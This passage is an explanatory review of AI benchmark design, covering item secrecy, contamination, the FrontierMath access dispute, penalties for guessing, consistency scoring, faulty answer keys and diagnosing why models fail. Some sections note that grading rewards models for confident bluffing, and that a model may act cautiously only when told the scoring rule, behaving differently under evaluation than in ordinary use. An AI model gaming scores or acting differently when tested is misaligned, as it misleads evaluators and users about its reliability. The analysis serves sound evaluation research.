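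### What should a designer keep secret?

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is the definition of the ability being tested and the evidence that scores reflect it. The SAT comes close to this, since its publisher keeps current questions confidential but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

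Designers who want to test commercial models need to replace private items regularly, because the items reach the companies that run the models. ARC Prize calls such items "semi-private". Truong and colleagues would also keep the scoring rule private, so that developers can't optimise for it. They cite economic research in which people who are unsure how a score weights different measures spread their effort across all of them. But a secret rule also makes scores harder to interpret and lets the designer change the rule after seeing the results.

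If a test's design is public, developers can use it to generate practice items. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried hiding even the type of task. Its *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and a model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch does not name the game, and withholds the prompt, example positions and transcripts. Companies still receive the positions when their models take the test, so a company could probably identify the game by searching its records.

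Outsiders can't check a test like this. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has a similar format, but Epoch has published the program that generates the positions. When an outside organisation, Generality Labs, audited the chess test in October 2026, it found that several Claude configurations often ran out of their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, without submitting a move. Epoch changed the procedure so that a model in this situation has to submit its best move immediately. Anyone looking for the same fault in the mystery game would need confidential access from Epoch.

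Secrecy can also make it harder to find wrong answers. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts, only 12 of which are public. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An update in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the set in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). By then, companies and journalists had been citing FrontierMath scores for well over a year. Open publication might have exposed the errors sooner, but it would also have made the problems available for training.

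### Dated items and forecasting questions

Instead of hiding items, a designer can keep adding new ones and record when each became public. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests, so researchers can limit each model's test to problems that appeared after its training data ended. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as mathematics competitions.

Comparing a model's scores on older and newer problems can also reveal contamination. Truong and colleagues mention an informal 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older Codeforces problems but none of 10 recent ones. All 20 were among the site's easiest, so difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

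A problem can remain usable after somebody solves it, as long as the tested model's training ended earlier. People or AI systems have solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch's benchmark since Epoch selected them. Epoch AI (2026) lists the solutions and compares their dates with the models' training cutoffs. As of late October, the latest published cutoff among the models it had tested was June 2026, before the first of these solutions. If the published cutoffs are right, none of these models learned the solutions in training, but a model with web access might still find them.

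Renewing a test takes a lot of work and makes scores hard to compare over time (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*). If one model scores 60% on the January questions and another scores 65% on the June questions, the second model may be better or the June questions may be easier. Testing both models on the June questions would settle it, if the first model is still available. New sets of questions also tend to be small, so chance affects the scores more.

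Forecasting questions add further protection because nobody knows the answers during the test. If a model has to estimate the probability that a central bank will raise interest rates next month, the answer can't be in its training data, on the web or in a funder's files. But the designer has to wait for the event, and needs many questions because even a good forecaster is often unlucky. A model with web access can also copy the odds from a betting market instead of forecasting. Using past events avoids the wait, but then the designer again has to rely on training cutoffs.

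### Data that models can use but not learn

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmark questions in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from. When a language model reads a question, each of its layers turns the words into lists of numbers. The model stores some of these numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole question again for every new word of its answer. The proposal is to publish:

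- the keys and values from every layer
- the output of the second-to-last layer for the question's final word, or part of a word
- the correct answer in ordinary text

The text of the question stays secret. A model can produce an answer from the stored numbers, but ordinary training needs the actual words, because the model learns by predicting each word from the ones before it. For the method to work, recovering the question from the numbers must be impractical, and the model must answer about as well as it would from the text. Each model uses different internal numbers, so there must also be a way to translate them from one model to another. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest preparing the data with one widely used model and calculating a mapping from it to each of the others.

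The first two requirements conflict. The stored numbers have to contain enough information to answer the question, so they may also contain enough to reconstruct it. Someone with the original model could load the numbers, add an instruction to repeat the question, and let the model continue. A developer might also train a model to give the published answers in response to the published numbers, without recovering the text.

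Translation creates another problem, because a low score could result from a poor mapping rather than a lack of ability. For most commercial models, only the company could run the test, since outsiders can't load numbers into the model's internal layers. Because of these difficulties, the format is still a research idea and can't yet replace private items.

### The dispute over access to FrontierMath

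Test items kept from the public may still be available to whoever paid for them. When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had funded the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that on December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support.

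A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to prevent leaks.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

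Replying to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said it had been a mistake not to insist on more openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the o3 score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for the score before testing the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 in any way.

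Several commenters replied that a promise not to train on the problems was too narrow. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can use the scores to choose between training methods, as with the repeated submissions described above. OpenAI's statement also denied this kind of use, but outsiders could not check it. In a Fortune newsletter by Meyer (2025), the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that nobody should take such results seriously unless the company is open about what access it had to the data and how it used them.

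Epoch later tested the released version of o3 and got a lower score. This is weak evidence of misuse, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI's own results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* also quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

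A more useful comparison is between problems that OpenAI could see and problems it couldn't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports such results for a later set of research-level problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 3 of the 28 (11%) and 5 of the 20 (25%), the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. But the samples are small, and the withheld problems may have been easier. Epoch could allow for a difference in difficulty by testing other companies' models on both groups, since access should help only OpenAI's. The results also can't settle what happened with o3, an earlier model tested on other problems.

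OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions, but commits to offering it on uniform terms and never exclusively to one company.

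## What do scoring rules and prizes encourage?

Keeping items secret makes it harder for developers to prepare for them, but developers will still train their models to do whatever the scoring rule rewards. Prizes similarly influence the people who write the items. A designer therefore needs to work out how someone could get the highest score or win the most money, and whether the benchmark is meant to encourage that behavior.

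### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with only a 1% chance of being right should still guess, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmark scoring helps to explain why models state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Pretraining makes such errors likely because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but this would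 lower its score on most benchmarks.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the rule in the instructions. The designer chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper misprints this as 2.) At 80% confidence, a model should answer, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

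Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains when it doesn't know the answer, and the other guesses, so on average it gets 70 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
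| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |

The right amount of caution depends on the threshold, so a developer who doesn't know it has to guess how cautious to make the model. If the designer states the threshold, a single model can do well at any threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Asking the same questions with different thresholds shows whether the model does this.

### Which tests penalise errors?

Some exams for people penalize wrong answers more than blank ones, including several Indian entrance exams and, in earlier years, the SAT, but language model benchmarks mostly do not. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers from 1 to 10, and judging by its marking guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. The researchers think that adding separate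 tests for hallucination will achieve little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

The main benchmarks seem to have changed little since then. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that still gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the argument published in Nature, again blames accuracy-based evaluations.

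Some benchmarks now report errors separately from accuracy. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, includes a hallucination rate as well as an accuracy score. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model up to April 2026, at 57%, but gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten when it didn't know the right one. That would mean about 38 wrong answers and 5 abstentions in every 100 questions. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, GPT-5.5 would score about 19, while a model with 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones would score 40.

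### Scoring for consistency

A single attempt at each question also hides how often a model would fail if asked again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that should be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but have, for example, new names or a different layout.

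The researchers, who work at Google, gave each model six attempts at every question. If c of the six are right, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all right is:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c.

| Right answers out of 6 | Score for one attempt | Score for four consistent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
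| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |

Multiplying the four scores in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 attempts right. This is a strict standard, since one wrong answer out of 24 lowers the family's score to 33%.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to get all 16 attempts right. The table adds two weaker models for comparison.

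| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

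Part of the drop in the last column is arithmetic. A model that was right 97.8% of the time and made independent errors would get all 16 attempts right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated in about 11 of the 544 questions, which it failed almost every time. It was almost always right on the rest. Its lower family score is therefore due more to questions it can't answer than to erratic behaviour. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

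Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they got at least one of 16 attempts right in nearly every family. This is a weak test of ability, since even a model with an independent 25% chance of success on each attempt would pass it 99% of the time. Scores for repeated attempts at one question are better evidence, and they show that some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, are more erratic than GPT-6.2 Astra.

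There is no human consistency score to compare with these results. Four people each tried the original question in every family once, and in the final set they were right 90.8% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four solved. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. People might also score badly by the strict standard, though many of their errors were slips they could have caught by checking their work.

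Consistency is still worth measuring, because someone who automates a task needs it to work every time. Scoring consistency also means that lucky guesses add almost nothing to a model's score. But *Humanity's First Exam* gives zero for both refusals and wrong answers, so it doesn't reward a model for abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. Refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 points.

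### Counting cost and effort

The opposite of consistency scoring is to give credit if any of several attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem would score 88% with 20 independent attempts. This scoring is reasonable when the user can easily check answers, as with computer-checked proofs, but otherwise the user has 20 answers without knowing which are right.

A designer can limit such brute force by giving every model the same budget, as the Erdős benchmark did, or can publish how much work each model did alongside its score. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, reports how many tokens, or short pieces of text, each model produced. The models with better scores usually reasoned at length before answering and used far more tokens. ARC-AGI-3 includes efficiency in the score itself.

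*Humanity's First Exam* shows why a single measurement of effort is not enough. These are the family scores at two settings, with the average number of reasoning tokens per answer:

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% (14 tokens) | 92.4% (204 tokens) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% (29 tokens) | 80.5% (6,616 tokens) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% (787 tokens) | 85.8% (9,852 tokens) |

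Gemini 4 Neon used over 12 times as many tokens at the higher effort setting without scoring any better. Extra reasoning can even lower accuracy on some tasks, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a set of tasks designed to show this. Results at several levels of effort are therefore more useful than one score at the maximum.

Token counts are hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently and may report their models' reasoning differently. Prices are easier to compare, but companies can change them at any time. Neither measure includes training, so a developer can make a model look efficient by training it on the task beforehand.

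### Paying people to write questions that models fail

Benchmark designers often keep only items that current models get wrong. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski argued in 2024 that such benchmarks direct research towards abilities that models lack, while easier ones encourage small improvements in what models already do well. Two contests paid people to find where models fail.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task added "not" to ordinary questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answered roughly at random, while many larger ones chose "dog". The larger models had apparently learned how to answer multiple-choice questions but overlooked the "not".

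Humanity's Last Exam asked experts for difficult questions with short, definite answers. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the final public set has 2,500 questions.

| | Inverse Scaling Prize | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for | Sets of at least 300 examples on which larger models do worse | Single questions that leading models fail |
| Prizes offered | One of $100,000, five of $20,000 and ten of $5,000 | 50 of $5,000 and 500 of $500, plus co-authorship for every accepted contributor |
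| Test on models | Public models, plus others that entrants could not use | Four to six leading models, before submission |
| Check of the answers | People answered at least 50 examples from each winning task | Expert reviewers, who did not have to verify a solution if it would take over five minutes |

Both contests had to guard against wrong answer keys, which make a question very hard for a model to get right. McKenzie and colleagues point out that simple true-or-false questions with the labels swapped would almost certainly show larger models doing worse. They had people answer a sample from each winning task, and these people agreed with the submitted answers at least 98% of the time. Their rubric also marked down tasks whose effect would disappear if someone rebuilt the task from its description, since the entrant might have selected unusual examples.

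Humanity's Last Exam was more exposed to this problem. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 of these stumped the models. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and the models failed all of them, 2,100 of the questions that got through, or 16%, would have had wrong keys. The filter would have made errors more than five times as common before any expert saw the questions. The real error rates are unknown, and some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but any filter that selects questions models fail will make wrong answer keys more common.

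### How many of the answers are wrong?

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using outside experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. The audit found that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). It found support for around 50% and judged the remaining 20% or so to depend on interpretation, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule of selecting questions that models failed.

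From their own audits, the exam's organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed, which they say is closer to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. Phan and colleagues add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so the published literature can't always settle them. That is a fair defence of the individual answers, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the answers are easy to verify.

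Some questions have more than one good answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a metal fatigue problem that requires assuming a maximum number of stress cycles. The official answer assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, so a model can reason correctly and still get no credit. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found only about half of the answers fully valid in a subset of questions already identified as problematic.

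Disputed answers make penalties for errors risky. Suppose 15.4% of the exam's answers really are wrong. A perfect expert would then match the key 84.6% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, each mismatch loses 9 points, so the expert would average 0.846 − 0.154 × 9 = −0.54 points per question and would score higher by leaving the whole exam blank. Designers need to check their answer keys before they introduce large penalties. Very high scores would also be suspicious, because a model that matched far more than 85% of the answers must be reproducing the errors, which it might have seen in training since the questions are public.

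### Other effects of selecting for failure

Choosing questions that models fail also makes the models look overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, models give a confidence level with each answer. GPT-4o was right on 2.7% of the questions and had a calibration error of 89%, so its stated confidence was typically far above its accuracy. But GPT-4o was one of the models the organisers used to filter the questions. A well-calibrated model that is 60% confident in each of 100 answers should get about 60 right. If a designer keeps only the 40 or so questions it missed, the model will look badly overconfident on them.

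Filtering out questions that models answered correctly can't fully explain the large calibration errors, because models that weren't used for the filtering also had them, such as DeepSeek-R1 at 73%. But these models may share weaknesses with the ones that were used. Questions chosen without regard to whether models failed them would give a fairer measure of calibration.

Failures selected from one generation of models may also predict little about how the next will perform. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that Google's larger PaLM models reversed the downward trend on six of the eleven winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize; McKenzie and colleagues count seven. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the downward trend from all the tasks. The organisers had awarded only third prizes, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter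 in real use.

*Humanity's First Exam* also uses a failure filter, but its designers took more care over the consequences. At least one of up to seven models had to fail each original question and each variant at least once. At least three out of four people solved the original question in 251 families, but a further audit removed 115 of those families for problems such as ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. Removing 46% of families after they had passed a test on people suggests how many faults a five-minute review could miss. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results appeared after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the failure filter did not depend on them. However, the researchers used answers from some of the tested models in the later audit and in choosing which variants to drop.

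### What do prizes for open solutions achieve?

Some organisers, such as ARC Prize, offer prizes for solving a benchmark but pay only if the winners publish their work. Publication lets other people run a solution on new items, look for shortcuts in the code and build on the method. They can do much less of this when a score comes from a company's private model.

The Inverse Scaling Prize shows the value of publishing test tasks. Its organisers released the winning tasks, which allowed other researchers to test them on larger models and find that some of the trends reversed.

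The condition also excludes some of the strongest competitors. A company is unlikely to publish a method that is worth more to it than the prize, and an entrant can't publish a commercial model that belongs to someone else. The best open solution may therefore score well below the best private one. Organisers can keep a separate leaderboard for closed models, but its scores will be harder to check. Publishing a program also doesn't prevent overfitting, because the program may still contain rules written for one benchmark.

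### Does each new rule create a new target?

An obvious objection to all these reforms is that developers will optimise for the new rule as they did for the old one. McKenzie and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which developers train a model on an imperfect substitute for what they want, and its real performance can improve at first and then decline even as the substitute score keeps rising.

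Each rule has its own weakness. A developer can make a model more consistent by reducing the randomness in its answers, but the model will then repeat its mistakes as well as its right answers. Variants offer some protection because the same answer will not fit all of them. A company can reduce the measured cost of a test by cutting its prices or training a small model for that test alone. None of the rules stops a company from testing many versions privately and publishing the best result.

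Still, some scoring rules make better targets than others. Ordinary grading can reward developers for teaching a model to bluff, which users don't want. If a test states its penalty for wrong answers and has a sound answer key, a model scores highest by answering only when it is likely enough to be right, which is also useful outside the test.

A model may still learn to be cautious only when the prompt states the scoring rule. In ordinary use, nobody tells it that an error will lose 3 points. A designer could check for this by asking some of the questions as a normal user would, without mentioning points or thresholds, and comparing how often the model gives a confident wrong answer in the two conditions.

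## How can a wrong answer be traced to its cause?

A scoring rule sets the penalty for a wrong answer regardless of its cause. A model may fail on an unfamiliar problem for several reasons, and an inability to generalise is only one of them, though people often take the failure as evidence of it.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model misread the task | Ask an easier question that depends on the same instructions |
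| It could not perceive the input | Give it an accurate description of the image or sound |
| It ran out of output space | Raise the limit or accept a shorter form of answer |
| It lost its record of earlier steps | Let it keep its notes and reasoning |
| It slipped while carrying out a sound method | Supply the method and check every step |
| The item was faulty | Have a person or a program solve it independently |
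| It could not generalise | Rule out the other causes, then compare a familiar version of the item |

Only the last cause supports the usual conclusion. Several causes can also contribute to the same wrong answer.

### Did the model understand the task?

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, the study of tasks with a replaced rule, pairs each task with a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the new rule.

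| Task | New rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | The numbers are in base 9 | Give the next whole number after a given one |
| Run a program | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | Pick an item from a short list |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops have swapped places | Name the starting squares of these pieces |
| Draw an object with code | The drawing must be upside down | Add a line at the top, which should come out at the bottom |

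If a model passes the check but fails the task, it has at least taken in the new rule. If it fails both, it may have ignored the instruction, so the result is weak evidence about its arithmetic or chess ability. The checks test only surface understanding, and the researchers relied on intuition to make them easy enough.

A model can also understand the instructions but lack a basic skill that the problem needs. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, test for this with easy control problems of the same form. Their main problem, called Alice in Wonderland, says that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The controls keep the first sentence and change the question. With 3 brothers and 6 sisters, they look like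 this:

| Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | 7 | The whole problem |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | 3 | Basic family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | 9 | Choosing and doing an addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | 7 | Counting Alice as a girl |

GPT-4 was nearly always right on the main problem with one pair of numbers and nearly always wrong with another, over 60 attempts at each. The models tested could solve the controls whatever the numbers. The last control is the most informative because it requires the same addition as the main problem. A model that passes it can count Alice as a girl and add one, so if it fails the main problem, the difficulty must be in seeing the family from the brother's position.

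Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the same structure in each version. The evidence for this is strong, since a model with a general method should not be so sensitive to changes in small whole numbers. Reasoning models such as o3-mini did better on average but still varied a lot between versions. The problem also stops being a useful test once a model has been trained on similar ones. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on such problems, its accuracy rose from zero to a high level.

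### Could the model perceive, write and remember enough?

Many abstract reasoning puzzles show pairs of pictures and ask for the rule that connects them. A model may fail because it misperceives the pictures. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated perception from reasoning. First, a model described each picture separately, so that the descriptions could not give away the rule. Then a model tried to solve the puzzle with these descriptions added.

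On three sets of puzzles similar to the original ARC, models did much better when given descriptions of the pictures in words. When a strong model wrote the descriptions, a weaker one came close to the strong model's usual score. Poor perception therefore held these models back, although describing a picture in words may also do some of the abstraction for them.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception is the first step, so the 80% may include cases where the model would have missed the rule even if it had seen the picture correctly.

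Supplying the missing information is a more direct test. *AuDiR* (2026), a study of reasoning about sound, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 59 of 201 questions correctly without help. It answered another 20 correctly when given the relevant rule, and the remaining 122 when given what it should have heard. The order of help affects these counts too. Because the rule came first, an error that either kind of help would have fixed counts as missing knowledge.

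The answer to a text puzzle can exceed a model's output limit. In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues therefore estimate the length of each answer in advance. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between pegs, they allow about 12 tokens per move. Eight disks need 255 moves, or 3,060 tokens, not counting any reasoning. If the estimate is over 85% of the model's limit, they make the problem smaller until it fits. They leave out any problem whose shortest solution would exceed the limit, and they flag answers that come close to it.

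The harness can also cause wrong answers by discarding a model's earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of interactive games, in a harness that discarded its reasoning after each action. A designer can test whether this lowered the score by running the same games with the reasoning kept and nothing else changed.

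### Items whose wrong answers identify the mistake

A well-chosen item can show which wrong rule a model followed. *Reasoning or Reciting?* includes the sum 27 + 62 in base 9. Seven and two make nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. Two, six and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100. Each common mistake gives a different result:

| Answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 89 | Added as in base 10 |
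| 80 | Wrote 0 in the units column but forgot to carry |
| 90 | Carried once, then wrote a 9, a digit that base 9 doesn't have |
| 81 | Converted both numbers to base 10 and added them, but did not convert the total back |
| 108 | Added as in base 10, then converted the total to base 9 |

By contrast, 12 + 13 would be a poor item. The answer is 25 in both bases and there is nothing to carry, so a model that ignores the base or cannot carry could still be right.

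One answer of 89 might be an accident, but giving the base-10 total on 18 sums out of 20 would not be. The comprehension check, which asks for the number after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20), helps to explain this pattern. A model that passes this check but keeps adding in base 10 has understood the new rule and fallen back on its usual routine, which is evidence of poor generalisation. Answers such as 80 or 90 suggest slips in an otherwise suitable method.

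Multiple-choice questions can also help trace a wrong answer to its cause. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) requires each wrong option to represent a distinct error that a real learner would make, such as choosing the wrong tense marker. It also rejects questions whose wording reveals the answer. For example, a model asked which part of a printed word marks the future tense can pick a piece of the word without knowing the language.

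### Is the item at fault?

Designers can catch many faulty items by having a program or an expert solve them independently, though the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam show that experts sometimes disagree.

Statistics can help researchers decide which items to inspect. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) covers 1,348 models and 5,761 items. Its method places models and items on a map according to which models do unexpectedly well or badly on which items. On this map, the 250 items of a navigation task formed two groups, one of 145 items whose right answer was always "No" and one of 105 items whose right answer was always "Yes".

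This suggests that some models lean towards one answer regardless of the route described. A model that always answered "No" would score 58%. But the "Yes" questions may also differ in content from the "No" questions, so a designer should inspect the items before blaming the answer format. To separate the two explanations, the designer could reword each "Yes" question so that its right answer becomes "No", then check whether the same models still fail.

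Auditors also need to check their own labels. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) examines 3,556 machine-written test questions that had failed a quality review. A keyword search of the reviewers' comments attributed 90.7% of the multiple-choice failures to poor wrong options, while a language model that read the same comments attributed only 22.0% to them. The keyword search had counted any comment that mentioned the wrong options, even if they were not the problem. The language model classified 21% to 43% of the failures, depending on the question format, as fitting none of the ten failure categories.

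### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Several of these causes came up in a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each puzzle can be made larger without changing its rules.

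| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
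| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, this decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to produce less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left.

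Giving the models a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the results as further evidence that reasoning models fail outside their training distribution.

#### The objections and replies

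Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted mostly by Claude Opus. The first objection was that long solutions exceed the output limit. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi solution takes 2,550 tokens with 8 disks, 40,950 with 12 and 81,910 with 13. The limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000 tokens, which would rule out a full answer only with 13 or more disks. An earlier version of the comment assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which made the largest puzzle that fits within the limit about seven disks.

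Lawsen corrected this and suggested instead that models choose to stop early. In one transcript, a model said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But a model that stops early has not necessarily made a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made wrong moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. Shojaee's group accepted part of the objection and removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

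The second objection invalidated the results on the larger River Crossing puzzles. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules if the boat holds only three people, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only puzzles with up to five pairs. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed with three pairs, a puzzle that does have a solution.

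Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, though there were too few trials for a precise result. Asking for a program avoids the output limit, and the test shows that the models could express the method when they did not have to list 32,767 moves. However, the program is a textbook example, so they may have memorised it.

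#### Slips over many steps

Another possible explanation is that the models knew what to do but made occasional slips. If each step independently has probability p of being right, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

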